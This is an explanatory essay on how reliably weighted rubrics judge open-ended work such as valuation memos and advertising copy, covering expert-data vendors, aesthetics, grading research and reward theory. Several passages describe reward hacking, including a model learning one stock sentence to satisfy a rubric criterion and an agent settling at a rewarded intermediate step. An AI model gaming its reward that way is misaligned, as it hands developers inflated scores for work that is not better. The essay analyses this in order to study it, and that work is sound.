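# How reliable are objective quality criteria for professional work such as financial analysis and advertising copy?

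## What a rubric is and why AI developers buy them

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for judging a particular piece or kind of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. In the past few years, AI developers have begun to buy them in bulk from bankers, lawyers, doctors and writers, because rubrics turn opinions about quality into the scores developers need to test and train their models. People disagree about how far to trust these scores in fields like financial analysis and advertising, which have no answer key.

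### A valuation memo and an advertisement

In the first of two invented examples, an analyst writes a memo on a company that makes pumps. She expects the company to produce $50 million of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) next year, and expects that amount to grow by 3 per cent a year for ever. She converts the future cash into a value today using a discount rate of 8 per cent, the yearly return an investor would want for bearing the risk. A standard formula divides next year's cash by the gap between the two rates, which gives $50 million / (0.08 − 0.03) = $1 billion. She subtracts $200 million of debt, divides the remaining $800 million by 40 million shares and gets $20 a share. The shares trade at $16, so she recommends buying them.

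Meanwhile a copywriter produces this for a kettle: *Your tea, before you've found the mug. The Harrow kettle boils one cup in 50 seconds. $39, with a three-year guarantee. In shops now.*

A program can redo the analyst's division and compare her figures for debt and shares with the company's accounts, but it cannot settle whether 8 per cent is the right discount rate. At 9 per cent, the same formula gives $15.83 a share, which is below the market price, so her recommendation no longer holds. With the advertisement, a program can count the words and look up the price, and anyone with a stopwatch can time the kettle. It takes judgement to decide whether the line about the mug is charming or tired, and whether it suits this manufacturer.

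An outcome test can provide some evidence on both by checking the work against what happened later, such as sales, clicks or the accuracy of a forecast. But the pump company's cash flows will take years to arrive, and a rival's discount can ruin the kettle's sales however good the copy is.

### Why developers want a score

A task is verifiable if a mechanical check can show whether the result is correct, as with a sum or a computer program that comes with tests. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model produces several answers to the same request, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the high scorers more probable and answers like the low scorers less probable, and it repeats this over thousands of requests.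 Because the model learns from these scores, what it learns will be arbitrary if they are.

For verifiable tasks, scoring is easy and hard to dispute. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, rewards of this kind worked well in mathematics and coding, but no program could determine whether an answer to an open-ended request was correct. An older way to score such answers is pairwise comparison, in which a person judges which of two pieces of work is better. Developers collect many of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. This method can score anything, including the kettle advertisement, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a single number offers little insight into why an answer succeeded or failed.

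A rubric records the reasons for a judgment. Since nobody could read every answer that a training run generates, developers commonly leave the marking to a model grader, an AI model that judges whether work meets criteria or which of two works is better (research papers also call it an "LLM judge" or a "verifier"). Rubric training is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the rubric score, and some experiments have improved models this way. However, Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, notes in its guide to rubrics that most training methods eventually combine the marks into a single score from bad to good, which loses the detail. Reward hacking is also a constant risk. It means raising the rewarded score without improving, or while worsening, what the score is meant to measure. For example, a model that earns points for justifying its growth rate might learn one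 stock sentence that justifies any growth rate.

### Building a rubric and computing a score

Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as explicit, structured, independent of one another, and separately verifiable by different judges. They also distinguish levels of detail, using a scheme from educational assessment. A holistic judgement assesses the work as a whole, without scoring listed criteria. An analytic rubric scores several broad qualities separately. An atomic rubric consists of single statements, each true or false of the work.

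Most of the difficulty lies in turning analytic criteria into atomic ones. For copywriting, the blog tianpan.co (2026) proposes five analytic criteria: clarity, persuasiveness, brand voice, accuracy and conciseness. Each has a guiding question, such as whether the copy motivates the intended action. To get atomic criteria, which a judge can mark as met or not met, somebody has to decide what makes a kettle advertisement persuasive. Here is one attempt, with a matching rubric for the memo.

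| Valuation memo: criterion | Weight | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| States the discount rate used | 2 | Text search |
| Takes debt and number of shares from the latest accounts | 4 | The accounts |
| Calculates the value per share correctly from its own assumptions | 5 | Arithmetic |
| Gives a reason for the growth rate | 3 | Judgement |
| Shows the value if the discount rate is one point higher | 4 | Arithmetic |
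| Makes no claim that the accounts contradict | 2 | The accounts |

| Advertisement: criterion | Weight | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes clear what the product is and does | 4 | Judgement |
| States the price | 2 | Text search |
| Gives a reason to prefer this kettle to others | 5 | Judgement |
| Sounds like the manufacturer's earlier advertisements | 4 | Judgement |
| Uses 30 words or fewer | 2 | Word count |
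| Makes no claim that the manufacturer's tests contradict | 3 | Test records |

The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that a piece of work meets. Write *w* for the weight of a criterion, and let *m* be 1 if the work meets it and 0 if it does not. For a rubric with *n* criteria:

rubric score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The analyst gave her discount rate (2 points), took the right figures from the accounts (4), did the sum correctly (5) and contradicted nothing in the accounts (2). She gave no reason for expecting 3 per cent growth and did not show the value at 9 per cent, so she gets no points for those two criteria. Her total is 13 out of a possible 20, a score of 0.65.

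The weights also reflect the rubric writer's opinion. If the writer had thought that missing calculation mattered more and given it 9 points instead of 4, the same memo would score 13 / 25 = 0.52.

The last line of each table is an absence criterion, which the work meets by avoiding something, such as an error or an irrelevant passage. A presence criterion, such as "States the price", requires the work to include something. Under the formula, a blank page earns 5 of the 20 points for an advertisement, a score of 0.25, because it contains no false claims and stays under 30 words. Some rubric writers prefer to give a fault a negative weight, which subtracts points when the fault appears, and then divide by the sum of the positive weights alone.

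### Reliability, validity and completeness

Suppose two advertising executives mark the kettle copy. One finds that it meets all six criteria and gives it 1.0. Her colleague thinks the joke is unlike anything the manufacturer has published, and that 50 seconds is ordinary for a kettle and therefore no reason to prefer this one. He takes off 4 points for one and 5 for the other, which leaves 11 / 20, or 0.55. Their disagreement is a problem of reliability, which is the extent to which different judges, or the same judge at different times, give the same work the same verdict.

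Counting agreements overstates reliability, because two people who tossed coins would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Say two judges mark the same 100 criteria as met or not met and agree on 80. If each of them marks half the criteria as met, chance alone would make them agree on about 50 (25 that both mark as met and 25 that both mark as not met). That leaves 50 agreements beyond chance for them to win, and they have won 30:

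kappa = (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If both judges are lenient and mark 90 of the 100 criteria as met, chance alone would produce 82 agreements, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa slightly below zero. An 80 per cent agreement rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the judges marked criteria as met. The advice on tianpan.co is to have two or three people mark 30 to 50 pilot examples, compute their agreement and rewrite the rubric if agreement is too low, before paying for thousands of judgements.

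Even perfect agreement would leave open whether the judges are agreeing about anything that matters. Validity is how far a high score means that the work is good, or does what it was made to do. Every judge might give a memo 1.0 because the sums are right and each assumption comes with a reason, and the shares might then halve in price because the reasons were poor. (One bad recommendation proves little. Validity concerns whether high-scoring memos do better on the whole.)

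Completeness is how fully a rubric covers what makes the work good or bad. The memo rubric has no criterion about whether the pump company has just lost its biggest customer, and the copywriter could use a rival's slogan without losing a point. An author can add a criterion for each such case once somebody has thought of it.

### The trade in expert criteria

Demand for people who can write such lists has created an industry. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, cites an analyst at the data company PitchBook who estimates the market at $17 billion or more. That figure covers all kinds of expert training data, including rubrics.

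Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 as a hiring platform, now recruits experts for AI developers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced on November 10 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that this is twice its October 2025 valuation, and that Foody puts gross revenue at $3 billion a year and the number of customers above 100. According to NDTV, Mercor's two main rivals are Scale AI, valued at about $29 billion when Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025, and Surge AI, which Forbes estimates is worth about $24 billion. Snorkel AI is smaller, but its annualised revenue has risen to over $350 million, from roughly $20 million a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued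 at $3.5 billion* (September 2026).

Some of the industry's figures need careful reading. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts who earn money by training models. A September 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, cites a New York Times count of about 30,000 contractors, who together receive over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or a little more than an hour's work at Mercor's average rate of about $105. Divided among five million people, it would be 80 cents each, so the larger figure presumably counts everyone who has signed up.

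Foody told Gold that Mercor hires most in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law. Advertised pay varies so widely that the label "expert-written" is little guide to who wrote a criterion. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, lists Mercor's hourly rates as $60 to $180 for finance, $60 to $150 for law and $110 to $250 for doctors, while the average AI trainer across the industry earns $31. Surge AI has offered investment bankers $300 to $500, according to Al Bayan, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of $400 for civil rights attorneys. Mercor has offered poets up to $150, the Wall Street Journal reported in a January 2026 article carried by Mint. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, shows the spread within one category.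 On December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

Experts usually start by writing clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems hard enough to make the current model fail, and then correct its answer, Dagens PS reports. At Mercor, according to Gold, the experts next consult a team of others in their field, draw up a rubric and grade the model's responses with it, and the grades go back into training. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who used to teach at Stanford, bases her cases on patients she has seen. She phrases some questions as a worried parent would and others in the jargon of an intake form, and steps in where an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. At Snorkel AI, experts devise the tasks and rubrics, and AI systems do much of the quality checking, according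 to Reuters.

Mercor found that this method has limits in humour, a field close to advertising. It hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that people differed over what was funny, and he concluded that the company needed experts who knew the humour of particular places. In his funding announcement, he similarly acknowledges that an agent doing office work needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, by that company's own "quality bar". If so, a rubric for the kettle advertisement that suits one manufacturer might not suit another.

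Working conditions also affect quality. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, from October 2026, quotes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. An expert working under those limits has good reason to write the first criteria that come to mind.

Contractors who write rubrics also have a reason to let a chatbot do it. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A company spokeswoman confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that it had caught some doing so, but gave no figure. Snorkel AI openly uses models for checking, so its customers can take that into account. But if a contractor secretly pastes in a chatbot's verdict, the developer buys it as an expert's opinion and may then train a model to satisfy standards that came from a model.

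## Arguments about whether quality can be written down in full

Even an honest expert with plenty of time might be unable to write a complete rubric. Philosophers and education researchers made this argument long before anyone trained a model on criteria. But psychologists found that adding up scores on a short, crude list of criteria often gives better predictions than an expert does. Whether the gaps in a list matter seems to depend on how people use the score.

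### Sibley on charm and plain features

*Aesthetic Concepts*, by the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), separates two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can confirm that a painting uses pale blues, but seeing that it is delicate also requires taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than a personal liking. He claims that no list of features that can be confirmed without taste, however long, guarantees that a word such as "delicate", "moving" or "trite" applies.

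Sibley argues that aesthetic qualities depend on plain features, but that no list of such features can guarantee them. A vase may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, but things are delicate for endlessly different reasons, so "delicate" cannot be defined by a fixed list as "square" can. "Intelligent" has no such definition either, but skill at chess always counts towards intelligence and never against it, and somebody with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. By contrast, the features typical of delicate things (pale colour, slimness, a lack of sharp contrast) are almost exactly those of insipid things, and regular metre gives one poem power and makes another monotonous. Sibley also compares aesthetic terms with "contract", where offer and acceptance are enough unless there was fraud, duress or lunacy. An object can have every feature typical of grace and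 none that tells against it, and still not be graceful. He adds that naming every shade and curve would not help, because a shade that makes one picture succeed can spoil another.

The kettle advertisement presents the same difficulty. It has short sentences, everyday words and a small joke about tea, but many stale advertisements have these too.

Sibley concedes some exceptions, such as that plain features can rule out an aesthetic word. For example, a picture made only of pale bars on a fawn ground cannot be garish. A later paper, *Aesthetic Appraisal*, defends his main claim but finds his talk of "negative" conditions misleading. Sibley also allows that describing a face's twisted mouth and greenish pallor might establish that it is ugly. By his own account, a list of criteria may therefore be better at identifying failures than successes.

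He also objects only to lists of plain features, and sets aside the verdict that a work is good. A rubric can therefore include "The joke is charming" and leave the judge to use her taste, although two judges may then mark it differently. The argument applies less to the valuation memo. "Well supported" is more like "intelligent" than "delicate", because a sound reason for the growth rate counts only in the memo's favour.

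Rules that cannot guarantee a correct judgment can still produce good guesses. Sibley imagines a man without taste who studies examples, works out rules and "might frequently say the right things". To Sibley, this man has only guessed that a vase is delicate and has not seen it. Frequently correct guesses might still be enough for a developer who needs a million verdicts.

*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* starts from Sibley's thesis but goes further, arguing that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable even between very similar works, so we have no rational basis for preferring one to the other. If so, replacing rubrics with pairwise comparisons would not give judgements of quality a firmer justification, though judges could still agree in their choices.

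### Polanyi on what experts cannot state

One argument that quality can't be written down in full rests on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. The education researcher Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, summarises this as knowledge that people acquire through experience, not from written accounts, and pass on by sharing experiences in an atmosphere of trust. The argument is that experts draw on tacit knowledge when they judge, and nobody can put that knowledge into sentences, so a written rubric omits part of what they use. A creative director, for example, may know that a line is wrong for a client but be able to teach this to a junior only by working through a year of copy with her.

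The argument's doubtful premise is that nobody can put expert knowledge of quality into words. Knowledge that nobody can state is hard to distinguish from knowledge that nobody has stated yet, and Sadler himself describes how teachers gradually name vague qualities and then split them into finer criteria. A hunch that an expert cannot explain may also be wrong. Studies of examiners at work can test whether checklists miss expertise, which the philosophical argument cannot do.

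### Sadler on marking by criteria

Sadler's own argument is about essays, designs, clinical consultations and other student work with no single best answer. A typical published rubric for essays has 6 to 12 criteria. He once collected more than 50 from existing lists, and could have collected more. Any list short enough to use therefore omits most of them, and some essays will have important features it doesn't cover. A marker may not discover a decisive merit or fault until she sees it in an essay, after she has promised the students to mark by the published list.

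The criteria also overlap, even though they look distinct on paper. After scoring the first few, a marker may find little left for the rest to describe. Marks on separate criteria may also conflict with the marker's overall judgment. She may find an essay brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on each. According to Sadler, many teachers trust their overall judgment and adjust the separate marks until the total agrees with it. If experts who mark answers for AI developers do the same, their marks on single criteria partly reflect their overall judgment.

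Sadler attributes some of this conflict to adding up scores for separate criteria. Adding lets a strength make up for any weakness, whereas an expert may think that good presentation cannot make up for answering the wrong question. It also ignores how criteria interact. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example expects higher inflation and raises her growth rate from 3 to 4 per cent. If she also raises her discount rate from 8 to 9 per cent, the gap between the two stays the same and the shares are still worth $20. If she forgets to, the gap narrows to 4 points and her formula values the company at $50 million / 0.04 = $1.25 billion. Subtracting the $200 million of debt leaves $1.05 billion, or $26.25 for each of the 40 million shares. She could offer a decent reason for each rate on its own, but the two would be inconsistent because only the growth rate reflects higher inflation. A rubric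 writer can add a criterion for that pair, but six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations.

He proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them, or a work that is strong on all of them but still not good. The memo rubric fails this test because a memo can meet every criterion and still overlook the loss of the company's biggest customer.

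Sadler drew his observations from conversations with academics and gives no figures for how often the conflicts occur. Some of his complaints apply only to lists that teachers fix before seeing any work, and a developer can avoid these problems by writing a new rubric for each task and revising it after reading some answers. He also concludes that a properly done holistic judgement is truer because it is fuller. That does not follow if the additions are errors, and he lists several known faults in holistic marking himself: markers tire, grow more lenient, favour students they like and mark a middling essay down when it follows several good ones.

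Scientists have tried for more than a decade to list the signs of credible research. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, examined 23 papers that link research quality to signs an AI system could detect. She accepts checks for integrity, such as whether citations are real and whether the authors' code reproduces their results, but finds that nobody has produced a necessary and sufficient set of signs for judging a paper's worth. Good signs can also conflict, as when Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than its rival but at first less accurate. The long failure to complete a list suggests that more money and time may not be enough, though it does not prove the task impossible.

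### Crude formulas against experts

All these arguments compare a list of criteria with perfect judgement. Starting with a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, psychologists compared such lists with real experts, and the lists usually did better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) reviews this work. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results, much like a rubric score. Meehl's evidence concerned "proper" models, whose weights statisticians had fitted to known outcomes. Dawes shows that "improper" models often beat experts too, even when the weights are all equal or are random apart from having the right sign.

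The table gives his figures for how well five sets of predictions correlated with the true outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| What people predicted | Experts or other judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
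| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

For the diagnoses, 29 clinical psychologists studied 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 patients. For the grades, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon looked at ten facts about each of 90 first-year graduate students. The ratings came from professors at Oregon, who assessed 111 students some years after admission. The formula used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college, and the human prediction was the admissions committee's own rating. (That last comparison is weak, since Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the students.)

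The formulas that imitate judges come from a technique called bootstrapping. A researcher records an expert's judgements, fits weights that reproduce them as closely as possible, and then uses the formula in the expert's place. Henry Wallace suggested something similar in 1923 to find out how corn judges made their judgements. In the diagnosis study, 26 of the 29 formulas beat the psychologists they were modelled on. An outsider can therefore sometimes write down a usable version of a rule that the expert never stated, which bears on Polanyi's argument.

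Robert Libby tested bootstrapping in finance. He gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to identify the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average and the formulas imitating them 72 per cent, so the experts seemed to do better. But when Lewis Goldberg rescaled some lopsided ratios, 72 per cent of the new formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

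Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In his clearest example, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

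An incomplete list of criteria can measure quality more accurately than an expert does. Suppose that a memo's quality is the sum of four attributes, which vary independently and by equal amounts. A list that measures three of them perfectly and omits the fourth has a correlation with quality of √(3/4), or about 0.87. An expert notices all four, but her mood and the order in which she reads the memos add random error to her ratings. If that error has the same variance as quality, her ratings have a correlation with quality of √(1/2), or about 0.71. They would be more accurate than the list only if the variance of her error were less than a third of the variance in quality.

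Precise weights matter little for a similar reason. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones, because in a small sample they partly reflect chance. Dawes cites simulations in which fitting helps only with 15 or 20 cases for each item of information. The blog post *Robustness of equal weights* (2013) quotes a later summary by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who says that equally weighted formulas tend to match or beat fitted ones on new cases. Sadler read the later research less favourably, concluding that formulas matched or beat experts in some settings but experts consistently did better in others.

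The experts and the formulas in Dawes's comparisons used the same recorded information, so the studies do not test an expert who notices something that nobody recorded. For the formulas to work, each item must also count in the same direction, whatever the other items are. The ellipse study suggests that interactions between items do little harm on their own, since the experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying dimensions together, and a plain sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with those values. But Sibley denies that features count in only one direction in matters of taste. The formulas are therefore a better model for checking company accounts than for judging a joke about a mug.

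Sadler also objects to applying the research to marking because criteria such as "coherence" are not measurements, teachers choose weights at their discretion, and there is no outside fact to check a grade against. Dawes partly answers this with the example of a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Officials could not agree on how to weigh stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each, gave the three equal weight, and found a bullet that all sides accepted, though this did not prove the weights right. Memos and advertisements can be checked at least partly against later earnings and sales.

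### Paying for the part that can be measured

Dawes's psychologists scored patients, students and firms that nobody had altered to suit the formula. When a reward depends on the score, people have a reason to make such alterations. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker's pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate multiplied by the measured result. In the simplest version, he finds effort equally tiring on every task. He also enjoys working up to a point, so without a bonus he will still do some work and divide it among the tasks as the employer prefers.

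Any bonus for the measured task upsets that division. Extra hours now earn the worker money only if he spends them on that task, so he moves all his effort to it. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless unless he puts some effort into those, the best bonus for punctuality is zero, even for a builder who does not mind risk. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores had made the same case for a fixed wage.

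The result changes if the tasks help each other. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on tested basic skills and B₂ the value of a little more on untested higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures how far effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ how quickly the cost of teaching higher-order thinking climbs. The best bonus for test results is then

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (a positive term for risk and measurement error)

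When the two compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus shrinks, possibly below zero. A larger bonus is worthwhile if teaching one makes the other easier, which makes C₁₂ negative.

A missing criterion does less harm when meeting the listed criteria also makes the missing one easier to meet. For example, an analyst who must take her figures from the latest accounts will probably notice other problems there. But listed criteria can also compete with a missing one. If a copywriter has used 24 of her 30 words, each extra fact that a rubric requires leaves less room for a joke. Hullman expects similar competition in science, where researchers who work on the signs of quality that reviewers reward will have less time to develop better theory.

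Reinforcement learning has no close equivalent to the fixed wage. A builder paid a flat fee may still take pride in his work, but a model learns nothing from rewards that are the same for every answer.

### A theorem about incomplete rewards

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the problem in a form that covers AI systems. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, each of which has a minimum. She always prefers more of each, but limited resources keep her from having as much as she likes of all of them. She gives a machine a fixed reward function that depends on only some of the attributes and always rises with them, and the machine keeps increasing its reward.

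Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it, use the freed resources for a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the process could not have settled.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose an analyst has 12 hours for a memo and divides them among accuracy (checking), coverage (adding topics) and brevity (cutting). The benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so early hours help more than later ones, and the memo's quality is the sum of the three benefits. Her employer rewards only coverage.

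| Hours on coverage | Hours on accuracy | Hours on brevity | Coverage score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 5.16 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The reward raises quality at first because she had been neglecting coverage. Once she spends more than four hours on coverage, her score keeps rising but quality falls. The twelfth hour of coverage adds 0.15 to quality, but to make time for it she gives up her last half-hour of checking and her last half-hour of cutting, which together were worth 1.41. Rewarding more criteria reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. If the employer rewards accuracy and coverage equally, she spends six hours on each and none on brevity, and quality ends at 4.90. This is higher than the 3.46 she reaches when the employer rewards only coverage, but still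 below the 5.69 she started with.

In this example the damage stops when the hours run out. Under the second theorem, damage is unlimited if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute left out of the reward must be able to fall far enough. The machine then eventually drives the person's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes she chose to reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without the first condition, some incomplete reward exists that need not cause unlimited damage.

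Rubric training does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. A model in training may be wasting effort, in which case it can improve accuracy and coverage together. A rubric score also stops at 1.0, whereas the theorem assumes that improving the attributes the reward mentions can always raise it. Once a memo meets every criterion, the model gains no reward by sacrificing more of the qualities the rubric leaves out. The theorem also describes only where the process ends, so developers need experiments that measure reward hacking to learn how soon quality will begin to fall.

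Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the machine can hold every unmentioned attribute steady, a suitable reward for the others is safe, but it is hard to protect qualities that nobody has listed. The person can also revise the reward as she goes. If the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for her to react, she can guarantee improvement by rewarding whichever attribute matters most at the moment, until the leading attributes matter equally. In the example, the employer would stop rewarding coverage at four hours.

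### How hard the score is pushed

Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter seems to conflict with *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which proves that even a slight error in a reward can be disastrous. In its main example, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the real goal but must then go a long time without any reward. If the designer adds even a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying at that step permanently. A rubric that gives points for citing sources, which are a means to accuracy, could have the same flaw even if it omits nothing.

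The two formulas from Dawes, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, show how both findings can be true. They rank existing works in much the same order. But suppose a writer has ten hours to divide between X and Y, each hour adds one point to whichever she works on, and she works only for the score. She will spend all ten hours on Y under the first formula and all ten on X under the second. The work that scores highest on the first formula gets 10 points on the second, half the maximum.

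An incomplete rubric is therefore least risky when used to compare work that people wrote without it in mind. Using it to pick the highest scorer from a few drafts adds some risk, but the result is still one of those drafts. Training a model on the rubric over thousands of rounds changes what the model writes, and the longer training continues, the more it can raise scores at the expense of qualities the rubric leaves out.

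## Studies of human judges with and without criteria

Sadler based his case against fixed criteria largely on conversations with academics. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) criticizes several critics for relying on anecdote in this way and calls on researchers to test the limits of rubrics instead. The usual test is to give several qualified people the same work and compare their verdicts. Most results come from classrooms and examinations, so they bear only indirectly on memos and advertisements.

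### Experts grading without set criteria

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. To see how people grade when nobody tells them how, they drew the readers from six groups: English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94 per cent got seven, eight or all nine.

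Those figures overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a single unusual one can add another grade to the range. The median correlation between two readers is a better guide, but at 0.31 it is still low. One reader's grades account for about a tenth of the variation in another's (0.31² ≈ 0.10). More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the tastes of individual readers. The rest reflected some common agreement about merit, plus five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together.

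When readers disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, a rubric can resolve the disagreement by specifying one school's priorities, but it helps less when a reader is tired. Recruiting readers from a single profession would not have solved the problem of disagreement either, since readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with others in their own field.

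People may agree better when the task is simpler. Thompson's *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* cites research, some of it by Diederich, in which English teachers agreed consistently when they sorted papers quickly by general impression. Thompson adds that nobody knew which qualities the teachers had based their sorting on.

Specialists judging work in their own field do somewhat better. In 1968, Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart compared the grades that 17 American law professors gave the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl's *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and AI models grade written legal answers, puts the reliability of a single professor at 0.58. This is an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the essays rather than from the judges. It would be 1 if all the professors gave each essay the same grade.

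Giving graders a model answer doesn't stop them from disagreeing. Nagl also describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. All had the model solution, but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average.

Investors disagree on a similar scale. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an exercise in which 42 experienced investors at one firm estimated the fair value of a share. All worked from the same one-page description of the business, with simplified accounts for three years and projections for two more. The median gap between two investors' estimates was 41 per cent of the average of the two.

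For the pump company, a gap of that size around an average of $20 would mean one investor valuing the shares at $15.90 and another at $24.10. With the shares trading at $16, the first would have no reason to buy and the second would consider them underpriced. The exercise did not show which investors were right, but they could not all have been. Both could meet a criterion such as "Calculates the value per share correctly from its own assumptions", so that criterion does little to show whose valuation is right.

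### How much a rubric helps

In a 2007 review of research on rubrics, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby found that rubrics raise agreement between judges. According to Nagl's summary, rubrics work best when they are analytic, written for the specific task, and accompanied by sample answers or training for the judges. In *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010), Reddy and Andrade likewise report that rubrics can lead judges to interpret student work in relatively similar ways, but they call for more attention to validity. A central concern in the validity studies they cover was whether the rubric's language was clear and appropriate. Clear language helps judges understand a rubric, but it is weak evidence that work with high scores is good.

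Nagl reports on another German law exam, a mock exam in public law. Grades were spread over 5.25 points in a group of correctors without a grading scheme and over 2.94 points in a group that had one. The spread was 44 per cent smaller in the group with the scheme, but a grade could still depend a lot on luck.

Nagl says disagreement persists partly because some judges are harsher than others and because judges read the same criterion differently. In one project on law marking, shared criteria did not produce consistent marks without moderation, in which markers compare and adjust their decisions. Organisers of high-stakes exams therefore add safeguards that a developer who buys only the rubric does not get. They train markers on common scripts, slip in scripts with known scores to catch anyone whose standards have drifted, and have two people mark the same answer independently.

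Rubrics also did badly when tested directly against pairwise comparison. Practising attorneys judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks. Researchers had produced the answers at three levels of quality by varying the model's instructions. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their choices correlated at 0.91 with the intended order. When they scored answers with rubrics, the correlation was 0.15, and they agreed with one another only moderately (0.44).

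Nagl has reservations about this result. The artificial quality levels made answers better or worse in every respect at once, which suits an overall comparison. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover. Also, nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand. Still, attorneys using rubrics written by other attorneys could barely tell the intended good answers from the bad.

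### Agreement on single criteria

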